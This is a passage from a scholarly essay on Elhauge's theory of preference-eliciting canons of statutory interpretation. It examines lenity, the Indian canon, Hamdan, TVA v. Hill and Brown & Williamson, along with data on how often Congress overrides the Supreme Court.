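When legislators draft clearly beforehand, the unwanted reading never takes effect, so it does no harm in the interim and leaves no override to count. Critics say that Congress rarely overrides the courts. According to Garrett, Elhauge replies that consistent use of the canons prompts legislators to clarify statutes in advance, so courts have fewer occasions to apply an eliciting rule. This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because overrides would also be rare if legislators ignored the canons.

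Kysar (2011), in *Penalty Default Interpretive Canons*, shows how a canon can work almost entirely through its effect on drafting. She is concerned with benefits for special interests that a legislator hides in a bill, in terms too obscure for colleagues to notice. House and Senate rules require members to disclose some of these benefits, but neither chamber has a good way to enforce them. Kysar proposes that courts assume members have obeyed the rules, even when they have not, and refuse to give effect to a benefit that nobody disclosed. A legislator who wants the benefit to survive in court would then have to disclose it before the vote, when colleagues and the public can still object. Courts would uphold a disclosed benefit, so the canon would do little harm where members already follow the rules.

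The legislator in Kysar's example, like the miller in *Hadley*, has something to disclose, but drafters who never thought about hops do not. Garrett lists other limits on clear drafting. Legislators have little time, and they sometimes write text hastily on the floor to record a bargain. They may also think their words are clear because they know background that an agency or court later does not.

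Clearer drafting records what the enacting legislature wants, while an override records what the legislature sitting at the time wants, perhaps fifty years later. The difference may be small for a recent statute, but an eliciting ruling on an old one in effect invites the present legislature to decide the matter afresh.

Drafters can prepare for a default rule only if they can predict when courts will apply it, which favours applying it in every unclear case. But Elhauge limits the rule to cases where one reading is more likely to be corrected than another, and that may depend on which groups are organised when the case reaches court, which a drafter can hardly know in advance. The more closely courts follow his conditions, the less incentive drafters have to prepare for the rule, and the more the argument has to rest on overrides.

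### Answers that a court cannot give

The legislature has more choices than the court had, though the algebra treats a correction as a switch from one reading to the other. A judge decides whether hops fall inside the list, while a legislature can give relief only to farms under a certain size, limit it to five years, grant half of it, or grant all of it and raise the money elsewhere. Garrett counts this as a distinct benefit of eliciting rules, because they can make a more nuanced answer more likely as well as reveal which plausible reading the legislature prefers. Elhauge likewise writes that the resulting law can reflect enactable preferences more "deliberatively" than a court's estimate.

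*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) illustrates this. The Endangered Species Act protected endangered species whatever the economic cost, but Congress had kept funding a dam that threatened the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. The Supreme Court could either stop the dam or let it go ahead, and it stopped it. Congress then created a procedure that allowed certain projects to proceed despite harming an endangered species. The Court could not have created such a procedure by interpreting the word "endangered" or a spending bill. Garrett cautions that the choice of canon may have had little to do with the result, because both the majority and the dissent openly looked to Congress for further action.

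The algebra understates the value of a correction if legislation is better than either reading. Suppose a tailored statute on hops would be worth a fifth more than the better of the judge's two options. With the two-year delay, each correction is then worth 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90 instead of 0.75. Granting the relief comes to about 0.64 and refusing it to about 0.83, so the eliciting reading regains a little over half of what it lost to the delay. This applies only where the legislature has a use for choices beyond the two readings. If the dispute is over which of two dates a tax takes effect, a court can probably answer as well as anybody.

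### Cases that test the argument

If the legislature corrects every kind of mistake equally often, the judge has no reason to depart from her best guess. When *a* equals *b*, the condition for choosing B reduces to *p* < 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that A is the best guess. For example, if the legislature corrects 80 per cent of all mistakes, granting the relief ends well with probability 0.92 and refusing it with probability 0.88. A high rate of overrides therefore does not by itself support an eliciting rule. The judge also has no reason to depart from her best guess when it is the reading that the legislature would more readily correct, since following it also gives her the better chance of correction.

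Irreversible harm can rule out an eliciting reading or strengthen the case for it, depending on which reading does the harm. Suppose a statute is unclear about whether the owner of an old building may demolish it. If the eliciting reading permits demolition, a later amendment cannot bring the building back, so *d* is 1 and the best guess is the better choice however likely the legislature is to respond. If instead the best guess permits demolition and the eliciting reading forbids it, the owner loses some time while the legislature considers the matter, but the legislature can still choose either outcome. The ruling in *Hill* was like this, because Congress could still allow a stopped dam to go ahead but could not have restored an extinct fish. A single figure for *d* hides this difference, so a judge would have to estimate the interim harm from each reading separately.

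The argument also holds only if the legislature has a preference to reveal. If legislators do not care about hops, no reading is wrong by Elhauge's measure, and refusing the relief sends the growers to ask for a bill that nobody will take up. If legislators care intensely but are deadlocked, they cannot enact anything, and the court's choice will stand whichever way it goes. The legislature may also have left the question open on purpose. Elhauge accepts that legislatures sometimes prefer to delegate an issue to the judgment of courts or agencies, and a judge who hands such an issue back is not doing what she was asked. In all these cases the legislature responds to an unwelcome ruling with silence, so a judge would be mistaken to take that silence as evidence that she had guessed right, as the hop figures suggested she could.

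A legislature that corrects only the rulings powerful groups dislike is a harder case. In one respect it suits the theory well, because it makes the odds of correction very unequal. When in doubt, the judge rules against the powerful group, which then has to persuade the legislature to change the result. Garrett thinks the Supreme Court missed such an opportunity in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), when it held that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over cigarettes. The statute was more than sixty years old, and it was unclear whether the Congress that enacted it meant to cover products that science later showed to be dangerous. The tobacco lobby had long been able to block new regulation in Congress. If the Court had upheld the agency, the lobby would have had to seek an override. In the meantime the industry would have faced rules on advertising, labels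 and sales to children, but no ban. Garrett concludes that the case arguably met all of Elhauge's conditions.

Elhauge defends the ruling by arguing that the evidence about current preferences conflicted, so the Court was right to turn to what the enactors wanted. That explains why the Court did not simply follow the agency. But if the enactors' wishes were also unclear, it does not explain why the Court passed over a preference-eliciting reading. Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009, but this is poor evidence of what could have been enacted in 2000, because the correction took nine years and came from a different Congress.

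However, a lobby that can block a bill may not be able to pass one. If the tobacco companies could block bills but not pass them, a ruling against them would have stood, and *b* would have been lower than their reputation suggested. The algebra also assumes that the legislature leaves a right reading alone, but a lobby strong enough to pass bills might get an override attached to a large spending bill even though most legislators would have kept the court's reading in a separate vote. In the hop case, with the two-year delay, refusing the relief loses its advantage if the growers could overturn a right refusal about 43 per cent of the time. On Elhauge's definition, the legislature cannot overturn a right reading, because whatever the legislative process enacts was enactable. Garrett doubts that there is a single enactable preference apart from the package that carries it. A reader who shares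 that doubt will want to know how the growers won before treating their amendment as a correction.

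## The canons and cases offered as examples

In Harvard Law School's *Filling in the Gaps*, Elhauge claims that American courts already follow his default rules, though they use another name for them or none at all. Testing that claim therefore requires looking at what the courts do rather than the terms they use.

A canon that fits the theory should favour the side that would struggle to get a correction from the legislature, and the other side should be able to get one. Courts should also drop the canon when the two sides are evenly matched. Most rival explanations also predict that the canon will favour the first side, so the telling evidence is whether courts drop it when the sides are evenly matched.

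### The rule of lenity

Lenity is Elhauge's best example. If a court reads a criminal statute too narrowly, prosecutors find out at once, because they start losing cases. They have professional associations, and legislators like to be seen helping them. If a court reads the statute too broadly, the losers are future defendants, most of whom don't yet know they will be charged. *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* (2012) quotes a textbook Garrett co-wrote, which describes potential defendants as "virtually impossible to organize" but says prosecutors organise easily and have great legitimacy when they ask for an amendment. In her review, Garrett agrees that lenity generally fits Elhauge's explanation, except perhaps for some white-collar defendants, and notes that no party wins more overrides from Congress than the government.

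In *McNally v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the federal mail fraud statute protected money and property but not the public's right to honest government. It said that when a statute has two rational readings, a court should choose the harsher one only if Congress has spoken clearly. In November 1988 Congress extended the statute to schemes that deprive people of "honest services".

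*Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), a California case that Elhauge also discusses, is a starker example. A man attacked his pregnant former wife, saying he would "stomp" the fetus out of her, and fractured its skull. California defined murder as the killing of a human being, and the state supreme court held that a viable fetus was not one. As *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* observes, the legislature would hardly have wanted this defendant to escape with a lesser charge. Later that year, the legislature added the killing of a fetus to the murder statute, with exceptions for lawful abortions and for acts to which the mother consented. A court interpreting "human being" could not have written those exceptions.

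The amendment could not apply to Keeler himself, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Lenity can therefore cause harm before the legislature acts that no later statute can undo. Reading a criminal statute too broadly can as well, since a legislature that later narrows the crime cannot give back years already spent in prison.

Courts explain lenity differently from Elhauge. Solan (1998), in *Law, Language, and Lenity*, gives the two usual reasons: people should have fair notice of what is criminal before they act, and only the legislature should decide what is criminal. Neither reason depends on whether the legislature will respond to the ruling.

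Fair notice is a poor explanation for *Keeler*, because nobody needs a statute to warn them against such an attack. It better explains lenity for offences created by regulation. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the owner of a Chicago lunch counter bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired stamps in an unauthorised way, and he argued that the government had to prove he knew the purchase was illegal. The Supreme Court applied lenity and agreed. Critics reply that hardly anybody reads criminal statutes, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan has called the notice rationale a "rank fiction". Solan thinks that notice mattered less in *Liparota* than leaving it to Congress to widen the statute if the Court had misread it.

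The second reason, that only legislators may create crimes, is harder to distinguish from Elhauge's, because under both, an unsure court should leave the next step to the legislature. But Shadgett (2022), in *Unified Approach to Lenity*, concedes that it is imprecise to justify lenity by legislative supremacy, because reading criminal statutes strictly may go against what Congress wants. Elhauge's account answers that difficulty, since the court departs from the legislature's probable wishes only temporarily, to find out what it actually wants. When the legislature is unlikely to respond, the traditional account still supports lenity, but Elhauge's does not.

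The history of the rule of lenity gives Elhauge little support. According to *Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity*, English courts once spared many defendants from hanging by extending "benefit of clergy", originally an exemption for churchmen, to anyone who could read. Parliament responded by creating more capital crimes and excluding them from the benefit. The judges knew what Parliament preferred, but they used lenity to frustrate it by reading the new statutes narrowly. Judges acting as Parliament's honest agents would have stopped once it had made its preference clear. Current practice is better evidence, though, because a rule can outlive its first purpose.

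Some of that practice fits. Elhauge puts lenity after the legislative history, and so, usually, does the Supreme Court. Murphy (2019), in *Lenity and the Constitution*, describes the conventional rule as a tiebreaker that applies once a court has exhausted every other method of interpretation. (Justice Scalia and Chief Justice Roberts have both preferred to apply it before turning to legislative history.)

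Solan also reports that the Court of the 1980s and 1990s applied lenity more readily to ambiguous statutes than to vague ones. He explains this by the way people form concepts, but it fits Elhauge's theory too, since courts that used lenity to draw out corrections would use it where correction is easy. The ambiguous statute in *Liparota* had two definite readings, and Congress could replace the Court's reading with the other by a short amendment. A vague phrase has to be applied to new facts again and again, so no single amendment settles it. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), for example, the Court read the vague phrase "deceptive device" broadly enough to cover a lawyer who traded shares on information about his firm's client.

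Other rulings fit Elhauge's theory less well. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), a gun maker sold a kit for turning a handgun into a rifle. Some of the parts could also make a short-barrelled rifle, and federal law imposed a $200 tax on making one. Although this was a civil tax case, the Court applied lenity in the company's favour because the same statute carried criminal penalties. Gun makers have allies in Congress, so Congress was probably about as likely to correct a ruling against the company as a ruling for it, and a court following Elhauge's conditions would have had little reason to favour the company. The traditional account can explain the ruling, because it applies lenity regardless of how well organised the defendant is.

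Solan also notes in a footnote that Congress rarely overrides rulings that apply lenity. If so, *McNally* is an exception. *Major-Questions Lenity* (Johnson 2025) argues that whether a defendant gets a narrow reading today depends largely on the court's discretion. Elhauge himself predicts that courts will apply lenity unevenly, but he still has to show that the unevenness depends on how likely the legislature is to correct the ruling. The gun case suggests that it sometimes depends on something else.

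### Legislatures that tried to abolish lenity

Many state legislatures have told their courts to stop using the rule of lenity. California did so in 1871 and New York in 1881, both directing courts to read criminal statutes according to the "fair import" of their terms. *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* counts eleven states that explicitly bar lenity. Other states tell courts to read criminal statutes liberally, or to depart from the literal words when that serves the legislature's intent.

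Courts have often continued to construe criminal statutes strictly after legislatures abolished the rule. In 1983 an Arizona appeals court acknowledged that a state statute had abolished strict construction, but held that lenity "nevertheless" required it to resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour. In 1966 New York's highest court held that a false driving licence was not an "instrument" under a statute against filing forged ones. In 1932 a California court acquitted a court-appointed receiver who had embezzled from an estate. It said both that strict construction did not apply and that courts should always resolve doubtful language in favour of the accused, which Solan calls "double-talk".

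In *Keeler* the court quoted the anti-lenity statute and then relied on fair warning, the usual justification for lenity. California's supreme court tried to resolve this inconsistency in *People v. Avery* (2002). It said that a court should not strain to find a reading that helps the defendant, but may prefer one when it could otherwise only guess at what the statute means. *Fair Notice About Fair Notice* finds this unconvincing, because the state's courts had also applied lenity when they were far from having to guess. It adds that a rule meant to give people notice fails to do so when nobody can predict whether a court will apply it.

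These statutes are awkward for Elhauge's theory. A statute against lenity is the plainest possible evidence of what a legislature wants, and Elhauge himself says that state codes of construction provide valuable evidence about which default rules satisfy political preferences. Judges trying to satisfy those preferences would have obeyed the statutes. Solan offers a simpler explanation, which is that courts keep lenity because they need a way to break ties and because they care about notice and about who makes criminal law.

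According to Murphy, Elhauge regards lenity as a default rule that a legislature may switch off for a particular crime, but doubts that it could constitutionally abolish the rule altogether. Murphy tentatively concludes that Congress could greatly restrict lenity, but that courts would have to keep it as a tiebreaker of last resort.

The statutes count less against Elhauge's argument if they mean only that a court should look for the legislature's purpose before it favors the defendant. Elhauge recommends that order too, and Solan finds that New York's courts follow something like it, rejecting unnaturally narrow readings and using lenity only when they have no better guide. On this view, the legislatures objected to strict construction as a starting point and left open how a court should break a tie. But the New York and California provisions don't direct courts to break ties so as to provoke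 an amendment, and the courts did not say they were doing so.

### The canon favouring Indian tribes

Courts also read unclear federal statutes about Indian tribes in the tribes' favour. Elhauge classes this canon with lenity, as a rule that protects groups that would struggle to get Congress to override a ruling against them. *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987) fits his account very well. The Supreme Court held that federal law did not let California apply its gambling regulations on tribal land, which gave states and commercial casinos strong reason to object. In October 1988 Congress passed the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which sorted gambling into classes and required tribes to negotiate with states before opening full casinos. The Act was a compromise, and it was far more detailed than any court ruling could have been.

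Garrett doubts that the canon still matches political reality. Some tribes now have money, skilled lobbyists and influence. Individual members may still be powerless, but in that case the canon may protect a tribe's leaders more than its ordinary members. Tribes have also persuaded Congress to override the Court's decision in *Duro v. Reina* (1990), which held that a tribe could not prosecute Indians who were members of other tribes. Congress restored that power, temporarily at first and permanently in 1991.

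If tribes can win legislative corrections, a judge following Elhauge would have to ask how strong each tribe is and apply the canon less often as tribes gain influence. Garrett points out that Elhauge does not trace how the canons should change over time. The usual justification for this canon is the federal government's special duty towards tribes, along with the history of treaties that the government wrote in its own language. That duty remains when a tribe gains political influence, so it gives judges a reason to apply the canon consistently.

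### The canon that a list excludes what it omits

Lawyers call the list canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that to express one thing is to exclude the other. The hop grower loses under this canon. Elhauge argues that it is a poor guide to what legislators meant, since people leave things off lists for many reasons, including never having thought of them. Garrett finds this argument convincing.

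Elhauge's alternative is that the canon prompts the legislature to state its preferences. He says that the conditions for eliciting preferences resolve the old conflict between canons and counter-canons. For lists, this should mean that a court treats the list as complete when the people left off it can readily go to the legislature, and extends it when they cannot. Omitted hop growers with an active association would lose in court and seek an amendment. A few scattered commercial herb growers might win, because nobody would press the legislature on their behalf.

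This clear prediction is the opposite of what most people would expect from judges who favour the influential. Garrett thinks it "extraordinarily unlikely" that judges have any such aim. Judges often say they use linguistic canons to work out what the enacting legislators understood by the text. She also cites James Brudney and Corey Ditslear, who found that the Supreme Court used canons inconsistently in its workplace cases from 1969 to 2003. That finding doesn't support either side, because Elhauge expects inconsistency too. To decide between them, somebody would have to sort the cases by how easily each losing side could have obtained a correction.

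### Hamdan and the Military Commissions Act

In November 2001 President George W. Bush ordered that military commissions, tribunals outside the ordinary courts, could try foreigners suspected of terrorism. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, was one of the first people charged. On 29 June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to three. It held that the commissions' procedures did not comply with the federal code of military justice or the Geneva Conventions. It also interpreted a December 2005 statute limiting detainees' access to the courts as not applying to cases like his.

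Elhauge treats the ruling as a clear example of a preference-eliciting decision. The detainees had no political influence, so it was "entirely predictable" that Congress would override a decision in their favour, and the override would show what could be enacted.

The veto made the odds of correction still more unequal. If the Court had upheld the commissions, a Congress that disliked them would have needed two-thirds of each house to override the President's veto. Because the Court ruled against him, the President needed only to persuade a Congress that his own party controlled. Katyal argued the case for Hamdan, and his account of it, *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), lists "Default Rules and the Veto" among the ways in which theory informed practice.

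Congress responded in under four months with the Military Commissions Act, which the President signed on 17 October 2006. The Act authorised commissions, set out their procedures, and barred the federal courts from hearing detainees' petitions for habeas corpus, in which a prisoner asks a judge to decide whether his detention is lawful. That December, Judge James Robertson dismissed Hamdan's own petition because of the Act, as *Hamdan Loses a Round in the District Court* (2006) recounts. On 20 February 2007 an appeals court voted two to one to dismiss the petitions of hundreds of other detainees, as Lederman reported the same day in *Initial Thoughts on Boumediene* (2007). The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 12 June 2008, holding by five votes to four in *Boumediene v. Bush* that the bar on habeas petitions was unconstitutional.

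Congress replied quickly and in detail, as Elhauge's theory predicts, but it had no power to enact part of that reply. Elhauge asks judges to serve enactable preferences within constitutional limits, so by his standard that part did not count as a correction. The Supreme Court had to remove it in a second case.

The word "predictable" also raises a difficulty. In the algebra of eliciting, an eliciting reading leads to an override with probability *pb*, where *p* is the probability that the legislature wants the other reading and *b* is the probability that it then acts on that wish. An override is nearly certain only if both are close to one. But if *p* was close to one, the Court already had a good estimate of what Congress wanted, and Elhauge's rules tell a judge with a good estimate to follow it. Elhauge can reply that nobody could have predicted the details of the new procedures. That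 is a fair defence of the ruling, but the gain then comes from the details Congress supplied, since the Court could have guessed which side Congress would take.

Justice Breyer, writing for four justices, gave a simpler reason for looking to Congress. He said that nothing prevented the President from going back to Congress for the authority he believed he needed. On that view, Hamdan won because the President needed Congress's permission and did not have it, whether or not Congress was likely to grant it.

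After *Boumediene*, judges had to decide whom the government could detain and on what evidence. *The Emerging Law of Detentions* (Wittes, Chesney and Benhalim, 2010) reports that by January 2010 President Obama had decided not to ask for new legislation on detention at Guantánamo and Congress had shown no interest in passing any, so judges were writing the rules themselves. The detainees were no more powerful than before, but the President no longer wanted a statute. This suggests that the response in 2006 depended heavily on the President asking for it. Garrett quotes Elhauge as saying that judges should not base the odds of correction on the "political vagaries of the moment", but in this field the odds depended largely on them.

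### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the Supreme Court relied on the plain language of the Endangered Species Act to stop the almost finished Tellico Dam. It decided the case on 15 June 1978, by six votes to three. Garrett reports that Elhauge counts the case as an example of a linguistic canon prompting a legislative response.

Congress responded that November by creating a committee of senior officials that could exempt a project from the Act if five of its seven members agreed. The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption, finding that the dam was not worth completing even though most of the money had already been spent. Supporters of the dam then put an exemption for Tellico alone into a spending bill. President Carter signed the bill on 25 September 1979, and the Tennessee Valley Authority closed the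 gates and began filling the reservoir two months later.

Elhauge's account fits the first response much better than the second. The committee was a careful general procedure, and it weighed Tellico's costs and benefits as Congress had asked. Less than a year later, Congress enacted the opposite result in a clause of a spending bill. Deciding what was enactable on the Tellico Dam therefore means choosing between the procedure that blocked it and the clause that allowed it. This illustrates well Garrett's argument that enactable preferences depend on the package, though she does not discuss the exemption. Elhauge could say that Congress's preferences changed, or that the exemption refined what the committee procedure had left unsettled. The record does not rule out either answer, but both make the elicited preference look less definite than his theory needs.

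Under Elhauge's order of rules, a judge should first consult evidence such as the official actions of recent Congresses. Congress had kept funding the dam, with directions that construction continue, after everyone knew about the fish. A judge who gave weight to those directions would have let the dam go ahead and never reached the eliciting step. The Court refused to treat the funding as an exception to the Act. That may have been right, but the Court based its refusal on a judgment about how statutes change one another, not on the odds of correction.

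### Cigarettes as drug-delivery devices

The Food and Drug Administration had long said that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In August 1996 it reversed its position. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 covers products intended to affect the body, and the agency concluded that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. On 21 March 2000, the Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* It reasoned that the Act, read as a whole, would require the agency to ban a product as dangerous as it said cigarettes were, and that Congress had passed several later tobacco statutes on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale.

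Garrett thinks the Court missed an easy chance to elicit a legislative response, because many readers would have thought the statute's broad words plainly covered cigarettes. The Court had relied on plain language in *Hill*, but here it turned to other linguistic canons and reached the result that the better-organised side wanted.

Elhauge cites the case in his opening chapter as a success for the current-preferences rule, arguing that the agency's reading plainly conflicted with what the legislature wanted. Yet Garrett reports that later in the book Elhauge defends the ruling on the ground that the evidence of current preferences conflicted. The two accounts may be compatible, since conflicting evidence is a reason both to withhold deference and to move down the list of rules. But a theory with four kinds of rule, and some freedom over when each stops applying, can be made to fit most results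 after the fact. Had the Court upheld the agency, Elhauge could have cited the case as deference to an agency or as an eliciting ruling against a powerful industry.

The statute of 22 June 2009 finally gave the agency authority to regulate cigarettes but forbade it to ban them outright. That compromise avoided the dilemma the Court had relied on in 2000.

### Whether the theory describes what courts do

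Garrett has broader objections to the claim that courts already use eliciting rules. One is that no judge states this aim. Judges do sometimes say that they expect or would welcome a response from Congress. Justice Scalia did in the racketeering case of 1987, as did Justice Breyer in *Hamdan*, and Justice Powell was sure in *Hill* that Congress would amend the Act. But none of them gave the prospect of a response as the reason for preferring one reading to another that seemed closer to what Congress wanted, and Powell, who predicted the amendment with the most confidence, voted to let the dam go ahead.

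She also asks how judges could have arrived at the same system without knowing it. They disagree deeply about how to read statutes, and nobody had set out Elhauge's framework before he did. Presidents and senators do not select judges for following it either. As far as she knows, no modern confirmation hearing has discussed the aim of satisfying current preferences, although senators regularly ask about legislative history. Elhauge's opening chapter comes closest to offering a mechanism when it suggests that Congress has seldom enacted detailed rules of construction because it is fairly happy with what courts do. But state legislatures that were unhappy with lenity did enact rules against it, and their courts found ways around those rules, so legislative approval cannot explain why lenity survived in those states.

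Another objection is that Elhauge counts too many canons as eliciting. He guesses that the Supreme Court elicits preferences in about a tenth of its statutory cases, yet his list includes lenity, other canons for the powerless and many of the linguistic canons, which courts use all the time. Garrett suspects that the Court uses these far more often than the rules Elhauge assigns to estimating current preferences. Elhauge might answer that a canon counts as eliciting only when his conditions hold. That would lower the number, but the same canon would then serve different purposes in different cases, and readers of the opinions could not tell which purpose it served.

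Lower courts also pose a problem for Elhauge's explanation. By Garrett's account, Elhauge expects the Supreme Court to use eliciting canons more than other courts, because its rulings are more likely to provoke Congress. But lower courts use lenity and the linguistic canons frequently. Garrett asks whether the canons serve a different purpose there, or whether lower-court judges don't know the real reason for them. Lower courts could be copying the Supreme Court, as they should, but that wouldn't explain why they would use the canons only when the odds of correction were unequal, as Elhauge's explanation requires.

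Elhauge replies that he claims only that his theory "fits and predicts" the doctrine judges produce, whatever they think they are doing. He expects resistance like that met by the legal realists, who argued in the early twentieth century that judges were using policy to settle uncertain law without admitting it. The realists could be right even about judges who sincerely denied it. He also points out that a ruling affects what the legislature does next, whether or not the judge thought about that.

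That reply answers the complaint that no judge has admitted trying to provoke a correction, but it doesn't answer the evidence about results. Several of the rulings described here did provoke a legislative response, but a canon can do that without existing for that purpose. To show that the doctrine fits his theory, Elhauge must also show that courts use these canons where a correction is likely and drop them elsewhere. *Brown & Williamson* and the gun-kit case point the other way, and, as Garrett objects, Elhauge relies on selected Supreme Court decisions and leaves out the dozens or hundreds that may not fit. *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* also borrows from contract law. It too links the Court's interpretive presumptions to penalty defaults, but it compares them with contract terms that let a chosen third party fill gaps later, for events about which neither side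 has special knowledge. When nobody foresaw the question, a court that fills the gap may be acting more like that third party than like someone trying to force information out of Congress.

Elhauge's remaining defence is that his recommendation stands even if the description fails, and Garrett agrees. Elhauge also argues that a legal theory should combine fit with justification, so the best one may be neither the most accurate description nor the most attractive ideal. He rejects the view that judges simply follow their own politics, partly because it could never guide a court. That may be a good reason not to teach judges such a view, but it has no bearing on whether the view is true.

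The two claims are also less separate than Elhauge says. One objection to the recommendation is that judges are not competent to weigh expert evidence about how likely a legislature is to respond. Elhauge answers that they don't need to, because his approach only explains the existing rules they already use to achieve the same ends. That answer works only if the existing canons track the odds of correction. If they don't, judges who want to follow his advice will have to estimate those odds themselves.

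## Whether legislatures correct courts and whether judges can foresee it

An eliciting reading is useful only if the legislature responds to it, and a judge has reason to choose one only if she can roughly predict when the legislature will respond. Scholars' counts of how often Congress overrides the US Supreme Court give some idea of how likely a response is.

### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

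Before 1991 most scholars assumed that Congress rarely corrected courts' readings of statutes. That year William Eskridge, a law professor, published the first fairly thorough count of such corrections. He and his assistants went through congressional committee reports from 1967 to 1990, noted every mention of a Supreme Court ruling on a statute, and checked whether the law Congress then passed had changed the ruling. They found 121 overridden decisions.

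Eskridge defined an override broadly. He counted a statute if it rejected the Court's holding outright, would have changed the result of the same case, or left that result alone but would change the result of later cases. He did not count statutes responding to constitutional rulings.

Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, applied the committee-report method to later years and found that overrides had fallen steeply since 1991 and "slowed to a trickle" since 2009. He blamed growing polarisation between the parties. According to the Election Law Blog's summary of his study, polarisation had also made the remaining overrides more partisan.

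Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, dated the fall later. Committee reports after 1990 contained much less discussion of court rulings, so searching the reports alone would miss many overrides. They also checked the history of every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 on Westlaw, a legal database that marks rulings a later statute has superseded or thrown into doubt. About half of the marked rulings turned out not to have been overridden. Using both methods, they found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

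| Decade | Overrides | Median years from ruling to override |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 3.8 |
| 1980s | 75 | 4.4 |
| 1990s | 104 | 4.7 |
| 2000s | 28 | 7.8 |

On this count, overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998, though every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three decisions. Westlaw takes a few years to register an override, which makes recent totals look lower than they are, but Christiansen and Eskridge doubt that the delay explains more than a small part of the fall. *The Conscious Congress* (Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, 2015), part of a later exchange with Hasen and his co-author James Buatti, agreed that overrides had declined sharply and that a revival was unlikely in the near term.

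They disagreed about the cause. Congress was more polarised in the 1990s than in the 1970s or 1980s, yet it overrode more decisions, so polarisation cannot be the whole explanation. Christiansen and Eskridge give more weight to a change in what Congress works on. After 2001 it spent more of its time on terrorism, economic stimulus and taxes, where court rulings matter little, and less on rewriting the statutes on civil rights, bankruptcy and procedure that the Court interprets most. The number of laws passed matters much less, since the Congress of 1995–96 passed the fewest in the study and overrode the most decisions.

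The cause matters to Elhauge's argument because it affects whether a ruling can prompt legislation. A provocative ruling will not produce a statute if Congress is deadlocked, even if the losing side objects strongly, but a sufficiently unwelcome ruling might still force a question onto the agenda of a Congress busy with other subjects, displacing one of them.

Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover eventually. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Court had narrowed protection against workplace harassment, and past patterns suggested the decision was vulnerable to an override. They wrote that if Congress failed to override it within the decade, that would support the view that the decline in overrides was a long-term trend. The decade ended without an override. They also predicted that agencies would fill the gap by reinterpreting statutes, and that courts would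 usually accept the results. That prediction relied on the deference to agencies' interpretations that the Supreme Court abolished in *Loper Bright* in 2024.

### Overrides that a ruling provoked

For Elhauge's purposes, a ruling must have helped cause Congress to change the law, not just preceded the change. Buatti and Hasen wanted to count only "conscious" overrides, in which Congress expressly addressed the Court's decision. Christiansen and colleagues objected that the total number of overrides better measures which branch gets its way. They added that a sponsor may have good reasons not to mention the Court, such as keeping a provision out of the news.

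That reply is sound in a debate about the balance of power, but the narrower count fits the eliciting argument better. When Congress replaced the bankruptcy law of 1898 with a new code in 1978, it overrode ten Supreme Court decisions. It would very likely have modernised the law even if the Court had decided some of those cases differently. Christiansen and Eskridge classify about two-thirds of all overrides as policy updates, and only about a fifth as corrections of what Congress considered a bad interpretation.

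However, many of the updates were also responses to a ruling, since Congress passed three-fifths of the override statutes specifically to override the Court. The counts also leave out statutes that confirm a court's decision, which show a judge what the legislature prefers just as overrides do. Christiansen and Eskridge cite research on tax cases by Nancy Staudt and colleagues, which found that Congress wrote the Court's rule into the statute in as many as half of its responses to unanimous decisions.

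### Who wins overrides and how long they take

The federal government is the most frequent winner when Congress overrides a court. A federal agency was noticeably involved in 70 per cent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those. Garrett cites Jeb Barnes's book *Overruled?* (2004) for the same point. Christiansen and Eskridge also compare rulings for and against agencies, which is more useful for Elhauge's argument. They find that Congress is much more likely than average to override a decision that rejects an agency's interpretation, and much less likely to override one that the agency defends.

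So the odds of correction are unequal, and in the direction that the rule of lenity requires. But under Elhauge's order of rules, a judge who had an agency's interpretation should usually have accepted it as evidence of current preferences, so she would usually not have reached the eliciting step in the cases where a ruling against the government was most likely to draw a response. The unequal odds therefore support his argument mainly in cases where courts owe the government no deference. Criminal prosecutions were always the main example, and *Loper Bright* has added many more cases.

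At the other end, Congress passed very few overrides that helped poor people or prisoners. Christiansen and Eskridge therefore propose, much as Elhauge does, that courts resolve close statutory cases in favour of interests poorly represented in the legislature. The list of winners warrants some caution because it does not show how often each group lost in court and then sought an override, and a group may have few overrides because it had few cases.

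Identifying which groups are weak in Congress is also harder than it may seem. Christiansen and Eskridge were surprised to find that women and racial minorities did better in Congress than in the Supreme Court. A judge who assumed that groups facing discrimination could not get a statute passed would have underestimated the chances of both.

Legislatures also do not correct rulings just because they are bad. ERISA, the federal pension statute of 1974, was among the most litigated laws of its time, and Christiansen and Eskridge describe the case law on it as impractical and inconsistent, yet Congress did almost nothing about it. Christiansen and Eskridge suspect that the banks and the unions were too evenly matched, and that no legislator wanted to take on such a dull subject. A judge applying Elhauge's conditions would have had reason to avoid an eliciting reading there.

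A judge would also want to predict how long an override will take. The median override came 4.6 years after the ruling. The average was 11.4 years, but a few very old decisions inflate it, including one from 1806 that Congress overrode in 2005. Overrides meant to correct a bad interpretation came faster, with a median of just under two and a half years.

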